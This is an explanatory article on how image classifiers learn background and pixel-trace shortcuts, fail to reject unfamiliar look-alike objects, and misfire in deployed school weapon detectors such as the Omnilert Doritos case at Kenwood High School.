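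Hermann and colleagues used the same birds to test whether networks rely on features only according to how well they predict the label. They built training sets in which the bird was 99% predictive and varied how often the background matched. As the background matched more often, ResNet-18's accuracy on reversed images fell much faster than that of a statistically optimal classifier. ResNet-18's accuracy recovered when the researchers enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed its colour.

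A network can locate a bird correctly and still label it as the wrong kind. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline the bird in an image and label each of its pixels by kind. When the background matched the kind of bird in 95% of training images instead of 50%, one network labelled 12.6% of bird pixels as the wrong kind of bird, up from 5.7%. The share it labelled as background rose less, from 2.6% to 4.0%.

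Waterbirds is still in regular use despite its flaws. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), for example, include it among seven test collections in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses a version with corrected labels and reports that most methods lose worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the rare groups changes. A method that scores well on the dataset's four groups may therefore not score well on a fifth. Because the birds are pasted onto their backgrounds, results on Waterbirds also don't show how much backgrounds matter in real photographs.

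### Camera traps at new locations

Wildlife cameras are a more natural test, since each one films the same background for months. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier for 15 animal classes on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken at those locations on different days and on images from nine new locations in the same region, with the same species.

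| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Animal cropped out | 8.14% | 19.56% |

These figures don't prove that the classifier had memorised backgrounds, though people often cite them as proof. Cropping removes most of the background and halves the gap from 22 percentage points to 11. Even with cropping, the error rate more than doubles at new locations, so something other than the background must contribute. Cameras differ in type, height and angle, and some use infrared at night while others use a white flash. Beery and colleagues also checked whether the new locations had a different mix of species, and judged that unlikely because the overall mix was similar.

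They also give an example from Clarifai, a commercial service that labelled cows in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one photograph of cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

Researchers still test on these images. *WildIng* (2026), for example, uses them to study classifiers trained on one continent and used on another. Newer work can also isolate the background better. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues tested 16 existing systems on recognising individual jaguars, which differ in their coat patterns. They made two versions of each photograph, one showing only the jaguar and one in which an image generator had replaced the jaguar with plausible scenery. Three systems matched photographs of the same jaguar better from the scenery than from the animal. Even the system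 least dependent on scenery, which was trained on wildlife, scored about half as well without the jaguar as with the jaguar alone. In a population survey, a system that relies on scenery may count one jaguar photographed in two places as two animals.

### When networks abandon a shortcut

Even a few exceptions in the training data can make a network rely much less on a shortcut. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) put coloured borders around small photographs from ten categories, varied how often the colour matched the category, and tested on pictures without borders. Accuracy was 78.2% when the border had matched in half of the training images, 74.8% at 80%, and 58.5% at 95%. With a perfect match it fell to 10.2%, which is no better than guessing. Exceptions in 5% of the training images therefore raised accuracy by 48 points, but it was still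 about 20 points lower than when half of the images were exceptions.

The paper's theory is less convincing than its measurements. The theory is that weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at every step, causes the change by pushing the network from a shortcut with large weights to a better rule with smaller ones. But elsewhere the paper assumes that the shortcut has the smaller weights. The predicted relation between the strength of the penalty and the length of the delay also did not hold for images. On Waterbirds, a small network trained from scratch stayed at 7% to 9% worst-group accuracy at every penalty strength tested.

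Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a different account, in which the amount of data decides. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total has two parts, the bits that describe the rule and the bits that correct its mistakes. If a complex rule takes K more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves h bits of corrections per image, it becomes the shorter description when the number of images n satisfies

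n > K / h

For example, correcting a shortcut that is right 95% of the time takes about 0.29 bits per image. If a perfect rule based on shape takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it gives the shorter total description above roughly 35,000 images. If the shortcut is always right in the training data, h is zero and adding more such data never favours the shape rule. Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark changed cues in the order that the theory predicts. Real networks do not explicitly minimise description length, so a builder can use the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect but not to calculate how many photographs to collect.

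Small categories are at a disadvantage on either account. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, point out that a handful of pictures often share one setting, as when every speedboat is on the open sea. They compared a network trained on equal numbers of images per category with one trained on very unequal numbers. The two networks used similar regions of a picture for common categories, but the regions differed much more for rare ones. This evidence is indirect because it depends on the balanced network using the right regions.

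### Shortcuts that people cannot see

A builder can notice snow or water in a set of photographs, but some cues are invisible. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They found that two images can get similar lists partly because they came from the same kind of camera or went through the same JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in the pixels.

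Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced this to the training data. In a large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to have been taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, so the camera settings are weak evidence of the subject. To test whether networks use such evidence, the team recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 JPEG settings, assigned one setting to each category, and varied how many images got their category's setting.

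The more closely compression matched category in the training set, the easier it was to identify the compression setting from the trained network's internal features. The network's accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training set. Its features also became more informative about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not tied to the categories, so the network had apparently learned to use faint pixel traces in general. In experiments with web captions, camera settings likewise interfered more with recognition when they were more closely tied to the subject.

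In unmodified ImageNet, the association between compression and category is weak (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), and its effect on an ordinary network is mild. Someone training a network on a small set of pictures may face a much stronger association. If all the dog pictures come from phones and all the fox pictures from a wildlife camera, the compression traces separate the two categories perfectly, and no one looking at the pictures would notice.

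### When context is good evidence

A classifier can be right to use the background. Gulls are more common at sea, and a person looking at a blurred photograph would take that into account. Hermann and colleagues accept that when two cues are correlated, the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some extent, so they count only reliance beyond that level as bias.

Bayes' rule shows how much a classifier should rely on the background. Suppose water birds and land birds are equally common, and the background matches the bird 95% of the time, however clear the picture is. A land background then counts 19 to 1 against a water bird. If the picture is so blurred that shape identifies the bird correctly only 80% of the time, a shape that looks like a water bird counts 4 to 1 in favour. The combined odds are 4 to 19, or a 17% chance of a water bird, so "land bird" is the better answer.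 In a sharp picture, where shape is right 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 19 in favour of a water bird, so the classifier should go by the shape.

All of this depends on backgrounds still matching the label 95% of the time where people use the classifier. If they match only half the time there, they carry no information, and a classifier that follows them on the blurred pictures drops from 95% accuracy to 50%, while one that ignores them stays at 80%. Context therefore helps when the object is hard to make out and the context's relation to the label is stable, but it misleads if that relation changes or if the classifier relies on it over a clear view of the object.

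The statistics of the training data only partly explain which rule a network learns. In Hermann and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, the bird was 99% predictive of the label, but the network still relied on the background far more than the optimal classifier did. The background wasn't much help in Beery and colleagues' wildlife images either. Even at familiar locations, the classifier made more than twice as many errors on whole images as on cropped ones, although cropping also makes the animal larger, which may explain some of the difference.

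Whether a cue is useful also depends on the purpose. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks sensitive to compression traces were better at detecting AI-generated images, a task for which such traces are legitimate evidence. But if a biologist wants to know whether a species has moved into a new habitat, a classifier that uses habitat to identify the species will tend to miss any animals that have moved there, even if its average accuracy is higher.

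## Categories the training set never showed

The wolf-and-husky classifier had learned the wrong rule, but it had a label for each animal. In use, a classifier is also given images that none of its labels cover, such as a photo of a coyote. Its output then depends partly on the negative examples its builders collected and partly on whether it can return no label.

### What counts as "not the object"

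People who build a dataset for detecting cars define "car" with pictures they label as cars and pictures they label as something else. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, pointed out that the pictures of other things can only be a tiny sample of everything that is not a car. If that sample is unrepresentative, a detector may be overconfident and poor at telling cars from other things. They called this negative set bias and considered it the most neglected of the biases they discussed.

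"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" showed how distinctive each dataset is. A simple classifier trained to guess which of 12 datasets a picture came from was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. With cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech101's cars tended to be shown from the side, for example, and ImageNet's tended to be racing cars. Since pictures of cars vary this much between datasets, the pictures used as examples of things other than cars may vary too.

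To test this, Torralba and Efros trained a detector on each of six datasets, using 100 positives and 1,000 negatives from that dataset alone. They tested each detector twice on positives from its own dataset, with 20,000 negatives drawn first from that dataset and then from all six combined. They measured average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 100 if every positive scores above every negative.

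| Dataset | Cars, own negatives | Cars, pooled negatives | People, own negatives | People, pooled negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | 68.6 | 58.0 |
| PASCAL | 56.3 | 47.1 | 53.8 | 42.6 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Caltech101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 | 71.5 |

Car detection scores fell by 16% to 20% on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, which suggests that the detectors mistook some of the unfamiliar negatives for cars. ImageNet's score rose, so the pooled negatives must have been easier for its detector than ImageNet's own. Torralba and Efros attribute ImageNet's resistance to the variety of its negatives. They take Caltech101's unchanged score as a sign that the dataset is too easy. In a separate test, a car detector trained on Caltech101 averaged only 22 on the other five datasets.

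These detectors predate modern neural networks, so the size of the drop may be different for newer models. The pooled negatives come from only six datasets, so the test can reveal that a negative set is narrow but cannot confirm that one is broad enough.

It is harder to tell whether a negative set is sufficient. Torralba and Efros use boats as an example. Nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, so a classifier can find boats by finding water unless the negative set includes many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats. They did not test for sufficiency, because that would take a huge labelled collection, but they suggested borrowing negatives from other datasets or searching unlabelled pictures for hard negatives.

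### Forced choice

A classifier with many categories often has no separate negative set. The negatives for "dog" are the pictures of cats, rabbits and the other categories. The classifier's last step is usually softmax, which raises e to the power of each category's score and divides each result by the sum of them all.

Suppose a picture gets scores of 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for rabbit. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probability of "dog" is 54.6/58.3, or about 94%. The sum includes only the three known categories, so their probabilities add up to 100% even if the picture shows a fox. The 94% is at best the probability that the animal is a dog, assuming it is a dog, a cat or a rabbit.

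Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 94%, because only the differences between them matter. Correcting the output for how common each animal is where the model is used does not help with the fox either, because this only moves probability between known categories.

In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, the engineer Pete Warden describes errors that users saw when they showed classifiers objects outside the training categories. One plant-disease app worked well on leaves but labelled a computer keyboard as a damaged crop. At Jetpac, where Warden had worked, people tried an early ImageNet network by pointing a phone at their own faces, and it returned "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". ImageNet's categories did not include people, but most of its pictures of masks and seat belts included faces. The network labelled a dinner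 plate "toilet seat", the most similar white, round object among its categories.

### Declining to answer

The usual remedy is to let the classifier abstain. The classifier computes a score s(x) for how familiar image x is, and gives its usual label if s(x) ≥ τ and "unknown" otherwise, where τ is a threshold set by the builder. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, or open-set recognition if the classifier must also sort the known categories correctly. The standard baseline uses the highest softmax probability as the score. Alternatives use the maximum logit, which is the network's highest output before softmax, or the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those typical of each category.

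Builders often set τ so that 95% of known images pass. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown images that also pass. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so random guessing gives 50%.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers better at sorting known categories are usually better at rejecting unknown ones too. On small standard datasets, accuracy on known categories and AUROC for detecting unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. On TinyImageNet, one of these datasets, better training and scoring images by maximum logit instead of softmax probability raised the baseline's AUROC from 57.7% to 83.0%, higher than more elaborate methods had reached. Softmax probability with the same training gave 82.7%,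 so nearly all of the gain came from the training.

To measure the effect of similarity, they also trained a network on 100 of 200 bird species and ranked the other 100 by how many visual attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, each shared with the known ones. The AUROC was 88.3% for the least similar species and 79.3% for the rest. At 79.3%, the network rates an image of an unfamiliar species as more familiar than an image of a known one in about a fifth of pairs. The number of unknown categories mattered much less. In tests on ImageNet, going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen new categories lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points, while choosing categories closer to the known ones lowered it by 5 to 6.

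Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the link with accuracy. A well-trained classifier's confidence tends to match how often it is right, so its confidence should be low on doubtful images. But this match holds for images like those in training, so low confidence on an unfamiliar species is at best likely, not guaranteed.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, offer an explanation for why look-alikes are especially hard to reject. A picture unlike anything in the training set mostly fails to activate the internal features typical of the category the network assigns to it, but a look-alike activates them about as strongly as a real member of the category. A score based on how typical the features are overall will therefore reject an unrelated image, such as a keyboard, much more readily than a look-alike, such as a fox.

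### A category for everything else

Another option is to add an "other" category of assorted pictures. The first difficulty Warden lists is choosing which of the almost limitless possible images to include, and in what proportion. If the category contains only keyboards, chairs and landscapes, the network may still label a fox "dog". If it contains a dog breed that looks nearly identical to a listed one, the network is likely to put many pictures of the listed breed in "other" too.

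Warden suggests first running a simpler classifier to check whether a picture shows a leaf at all. This check should reject the keyboard picture, but it would accept a leaf from a crop that the main classifier doesn't cover. He also recommends designing the app so that users point the camera at the right kind of object.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the list of categories unchanged and trained the network to be unsure about outliers, which are pictures that belong to none of them. They minimised

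average of −log p_y(x) over known images + λ × average of H(x′) over outliers

where H(x′) = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)

The first term is the ordinary loss, K is the number of categories, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. H is smallest when all K categories get the same probability. For the fox with 94% on "dog", H is 2.40. If each category got a third, H would be log 3, or 1.10.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, from a large set of web images. They tested with unknown images from other collections and set the threshold to catch 95% of them. The share of known images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. Using an "other" category worked less well, even with the same kind of outliers.

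Drawing outliers from more categories helped up to a point. For a CIFAR-10 network, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with outliers from ten categories, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. In experiments on text, outliers that differed too much from the known data weakened the detector, because the network could separate them by superficial cues. Giving difficult outliers more weight improved results on the hardest unknowns but slightly worsened detection of plain noise.

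Their results for another kind of model, which estimates how probable a picture is, suggest that outlier training helps less with look-alikes. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, outlier training reduced the false alarm rate from 76.9% to 43.2% when the unknown images were photographs of scenes. It reduced the rate only from 96.1% to 89.8% when the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, which has similar categories such as pickup trucks.

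A detector fitted to outliers may also learn to recognise the dataset they came from, much as Torralba and Efros's classifier did. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors to the internal features of trained classifiers. They tested each detector on new images from an outlier dataset used in fitting, and then on images from an outlier dataset that was not. The table compares a linear detector with a score that uses no outliers.

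| AUROC | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers used | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Fitted, familiar outlier dataset | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Fitted, unfamiliar outlier dataset | 91.7% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared when the detector was tested on an unfamiliar dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the one that used no outliers. The gap shrank as the researchers added outlier datasets, which again favours variety. Hendrycks and colleagues' figures do not have this flaw, because they tested on collections they had not used as outliers.

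### Unknowns that were not unknown

Many test images meant to show only unknown objects also contain objects from the training categories. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 images from each of the commonly used test sets for ImageNet classifiers. They found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scenes, and in 41.6% of those from SSB-hard, the harder ImageNet test that Vaze and colleagues had built. One picture of a flying fox had oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet category. The test counted rejection as the correct answer, so a weaker network that missed the oranges scored better on this picture than one that recognised them and accepted it.

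The researchers therefore built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 categories, and checked every image themselves. The best detector overall combined a vision transformer, a common type of network, with the Mahalanobis distance. Its errors varied widely across categories, and several of its worst categories were look-alikes.

| Unknown category | Wrongly accepted | Often confused with |
|---|---|---|
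| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | barn spider |
| Donut | 84% | bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | carbonara |

The threshold rejects 5% of images from known categories, so a detector that rejects only 2% of fur seals treats them as more familiar than the categories it was trained on. Yet fur seals and sea lions can be told apart in these photographs. A similar network trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has a fur seal category, labelled 92% of the same pictures "fur seal" and 6% "sea lion".

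Pictures that resemble nothing in the training set can also go undetected. With a different network, ConvNeXt, using the Mahalanobis distance failed to flag any plain black, white or grey images, which a covered or broken camera might produce.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, examined another flaw in the tests. If the unknown images come from a different source from the known ones, a detector can flag them for their photographic style rather than their new category. The researchers took their unknown images, 31,807 in 637 categories, from the larger ImageNet so that both sets had the same origin. They left out plants and animals, whose categories overlap in confusing ways, and pairs that people cannot reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins.

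Plain softmax probability had an average AUROC of 79.8% across 13 networks for detecting images from unseen categories. The best of eight other scores reached 80.7%, and the maximum logit reached 80.5%. One of the newer scores had beaten softmax by 5.5 points on an older test set from a different source, but it was 0.3 points worse than softmax here. Softmax was the best score for flagging all the classifier's mistakes, including errors on known categories.

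Two checks support the style explanation. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's confidence almost unchanged at 98%, but two newer detectors rated the picture as much less familiar. The researchers also applied the detectors to networks with random weights, for which no image is familiar. The detectors still rated blurred photographs as unknown and noisy ones as known.

### Results in 2026

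Recent detectors still do much better on distant unknowns than on look-alikes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that ViM, a detector that combines a network's features and scores, has an AUROC of 98.0% on pictures of textures, but 78.6% on NINCO and 65.5% on SSB-hard. The known objects in SSB-hard may explain part of its low figure, but not the drop on NINCO.

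Shin and Kim's method takes the 16 internal features most active for the category the network assigns to an image, and checks whether the image gives them an unusual combination of values. Adding this check to 18 existing detectors on seven networks improved AUROC on look-alikes in all 126 combinations, often by a few points. With the check, ASH, one of the better detectors on ResNet-50, rose from 78.2% to 81.3% on look-alikes and stayed near 96% on distant unknowns. On a vision transformer, ASH alone was barely better than guessing on either kind, so a detector that works well on one network may not work as well on another.

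The hardest current test uses mistakes in ImageNet. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,597 validation images that earlier reviewers could not assign to any of the 1,000 categories. Annotators compared each image with the most similar categories and confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 categories. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

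The researchers tested combinations of eight networks and 21 detection scores. The best combination still accepted 64.4% of the unknown images when it accepted 95% of known ones. EVA02-L, the most accurate network on known categories, accepted 65.0% with its best score, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. The people who built ImageNet had mistaken every one of these images for a known category, so the images are harder than most unknowns a classifier would meet. But they are a fair sample of the look-alikes that get past human labellers.

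Suppose a classifier with a false acceptance rate of 64% is given 1,000 known objects and 100 look-alikes from categories absent from its training set. It accepts 64 of the look-alikes and rejects the other 36, but it also rejects 50 known objects, so most of its rejections are mistakes. A stricter threshold would reject more look-alikes but also more known objects.

### Naming the look-alike

A vision-language model can get negatives in the form of words. It measures the similarity between an image and a list of names, and the user can add names of things that are not targets. Rozumnyi and colleagues scored each image by the share of its similarity that went to known names:

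s(x) = Σ_known a / (Σ_known a + Σ_negative a), with a = e^(similarity / 0.01)

Suppose a picture of a fur seal has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea lion" and 0.32 to "fur seal", and a much lower similarity to every other name. If "fur seal" is not on the list, s(x) is 1 and the model accepts the picture. If the name is added, "fur seal" gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of "sea lion", and s(x) falls to about 0.12.

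The researchers tried several lists of negative names on eight models. The table shows the share of the 655 images wrongly accepted.

| Negative names | Average of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None (best other score) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike the known names | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Similar categories listed by a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Correct names of the unknown objects | 13.8% | 6.0% |

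The last row shows that the better models could already distinguish most of these images from known categories when given the right names. This would not work as a detector in practice, because a builder does not know in advance which new categories will appear. The dictionary words helped little because the method picks words far from every known category, which tends to leave out the look-alikes.

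The prompt a builder uses to find similar categories also affects which ones are included. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes prompting a multimodal model to list visually similar categories from outside the target's own group. Its examples for a husky are gray wolf, black stone and red panda. Such a list might help a system catch a wolf, but it would tend to leave out closely related dog breeds.

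These models may have seen many of the "unknown" objects in web images. *OODBench* (2026) notes that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data becomes ill-defined. In this test, "unknown" means only that a category's name is missing from the user's list.

### When detection is possible at all

A new category often appears at the same time as other changes, as when a wildlife camera moves to a new site. Chaudhari and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, worked out conditions under which a program can still find the new category. They assume that it has labelled training images and a batch of unlabelled images from the place of use. A share α of the batch shows the new category:

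P_use(x) = (1 − α) P_known(x) + α P_new(x)

P_known, the distribution of known categories in use, may differ from the training distribution. The researchers call this background shift, where "background" means the known categories and not the scenery. They make two assumptions:

- some rule that the program can learn separates the new category from all known ones without error
- every kind of known image that occurs in use could also have occurred in training, though perhaps at a different rate

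With unlimited data, these conditions are sufficient. The ratio P_use(x)/P_train(x) is finite for images of known categories, however much their frequencies change, but infinite for images of the new category, because they never occur in training.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose all the dogs in the training set stand on grass, and the new batch contains dogs on snow and foxes on snow. Both groups are absent from the training set, and nothing in the unlabelled batch indicates which one is the new category. Chaudhari and Saria prove that the existence of a perfect rule is not enough by itself. For any algorithm, there are cases where such a rule exists but the algorithm's expected error is at least 50%. This is true even under an extra condition that earlier researchers had shown to be sufficient when only the frequencies of known categories change.

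The method also matters when data is limited. One approach is to train a classifier to tell the new batch from the training set, and to treat the images most typical of the batch as the new category. If the new category is rare, the classifier may mostly learn how the known categories have shifted. Chaudhari and Saria's method, CoLOR, looks for a rule that flags a chosen share of the new batch but almost none of the training images. Images from known categories still resemble some training images after the shift, so a rule that flags them will tend to flag training images too. In a simplified mathematical model where the new category makes up less than one in 1,024 images, Chaudhari and Saria prove that the classifier approach can do worse than guessing while CoLOR's AUROC exceeds 90%.

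CoLOR also outperformed existing methods in experiments on photographs and product reviews. But the new image categories were far from the known ones in the category tree, such as outdoor scenes when the known categories were indoor. Look-alikes are a harder test of the first condition. Fur seals and sea lions come close to meeting it, since a network with labels for both rarely confuses them. But no rule based on cap, gills and cup can separate a yellow stainer from a button mushroom. CoLOR also needs a batch of images from the place where it will be used, so it cannot help a forager who has only one photograph.

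## Look-alike errors in deployed systems

Researchers running an experiment can inspect the training images, change them and retrain the classifier, but outsiders usually see only the mistake when a commercial system confuses one object with another. The best-known recent cases come from weapon detectors in American schools. The public evidence does not establish that any of these systems had too few harmless objects in its training data, although that could explain the errors.

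### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He and three friends were eating Doritos while they waited for their lift. The school's cameras were connected to Gun Detect, a program made by the Virginia company Omnilert that searches video for objects that resemble firearms, and the program flagged something in Allen's hand.

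According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software estimates how likely a threat is and sends anything above a set threshold to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who can forward it to the school district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the times for that evening. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a police department representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

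*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the students' account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched all four boys and found no weapon, and one officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, lists the defendants as the company, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The students allege unlawful searches, inadequate school procedures and negligence by Omnilert. They seek damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or anything comparable until adequate procedures exist for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations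 and training staff. These conditions concern how people handle alerts and do not require a more accurate detector.

### One false detection, several human errors

The software produced a single false positive, which sent an image to a reviewer at Omnilert, who made the same mistake. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesperson, told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the image closely resembled someone holding a gun, so the monitoring team verified it and forwarded it within seconds. A minute or two later, the district's reviewers correctly concluded that there was no gun.

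A later error brought the police. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner quotes its November 2025 report. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

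Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. According to Baltimore County Public Schools, principals get these messages only for awareness, and the central safety office decides whether to call the police. The district's spokesperson had at first said that the principal followed protocol. Investigators were told that principals had been trained in person, but could not confirm it because the district had no attendance logs. They also criticized the district's loss of control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

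Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Under that arrangement, the false detection at Kenwood would probably have ended at 7:06, and nobody outside the safety office would have known about it. The armed response is therefore poor evidence about the detector's quality, since the same error could have had no consequences.

### What the inspector general found

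The inspector general's report denies that the software mistook a blue crisp packet for a gun. It attributes the alert to Allen's hand movement, "including its position and angle". He was holding an item near his hip or pocket, tilted a little and sticking out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds the object's reflective properties to the investigators' list of causes. Omnilert gave a similar explanation but assigned the packet a larger role. Mitchell cited the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The company declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy. Police showed it to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

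These explanations describe what was in the picture but do not establish which parts of it the software responded to. To find out, someone would have to alter the image, perhaps by dulling the packet's shine without changing the hand, and run the software again. Researchers discovered the role of snow in the wolf-and-husky experiment with a similar test, in which they greyed out patches of the photograph.

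Hand position is a plausible shortcut. Most pictures of a visible handgun in use show a hand gripping it, so the grip alone will predict "gun" quite well unless the training images without guns include plenty of people gripping phones, drinks and snacks in similar poses. This is a guess, because Omnilert has not published its training data.

Allen and his friends are Black, and investigators also looked into complaints of racial bias but found no bias. According to the Banner, their reason was that the software does not consider race or gender and focuses only on a moving object. Allen's grandfather did not accept this, and the reason is weak because a detector can make more errors on one group of people without having race as an input. This could happen, for example, if an object's outline is harder to separate from darker skin in poor light. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would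 show whether the detector makes more errors on one of them.

The report's two headline figures concern alerts in general. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged. Matthews's wording doesn't make clear how much of this filtering was done by people and how much by software, though people often credit the monitoring staff. Of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required police notification. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags (0.04 × 0.01) required police notification.

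The students' complaint treats the second figure as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this doesn't follow, because some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Jason Stoddard, who runs school security in Charles County, told The Banner that his district had had no false positives. But he also described calling parents after the system flagged children who had toy weapons, so he evidently doesn't count a toy as an error.

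This stems from a disagreement about what the system is meant to detect. A flagged toy pistol is a false positive if the target is a firearm, but a correct detection if the target is anything that resembles one. Under the broader definition, flagging a crisp packet that most people would take for a gun is arguably correct too. Omnilert's position that its system worked as designed at Kenwood makes sense only under that definition, but a parent who hears that a school has a gun detector is likely to assume the narrower one.

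### A clarinet and a Wi-Fi sensor

In a case similar to Kenwood, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown in December 2025 after ZeroEyes, another company's camera system, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes also has people check each detection before sending it on, but the reviewers did not catch the error. The student was reportedly holding the clarinet like a weapon, so pose may have influenced both the software and the reviewers here too.

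A third case often appears alongside these two but belongs in a different category because the system has no cameras. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes Hempfield Area High School's pilot of Wi-AI, made by CurvePoint, a Carnegie Mellon University spinout. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software checks for patterns associated with a concealed weapon. The system confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the result was "not near 95%".

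A water bottle looks nothing like a pistol, so this was not a visual look-alike error, but both are compact pieces of metal and may disturb radio waves in similar ways. It is also unclear whether the system lacked examples. The school had agreed to help train Wi-AI, which kept collecting training data during the pilot from students who carried binders and bottles every day. If CurvePoint labelled and used that data, the problem may lie in the signal itself. The company's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment.

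Even the hoped-for 95% would not have been much use. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of people without weapons would raise about 50 false alarms each morning at a school where 1,000 students arrive.

### False alarms when guns are rare

Guns are so rare in schools that even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical district's cameras record a million sightings a day, where a sighting is one person with whatever they are carrying. With 7,000 cameras, roughly the number Baltimore County gives for its own system, that is about 140 sightings per camera each day. Suppose also that a gun appears once every ten days, and that the detector finds 90% of guns and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless sightings. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for every gun that appears.

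false alarms per day ≈ 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

guns found per day = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

precision = 0.09 / (10 + 0.09) ≈ 0.9%

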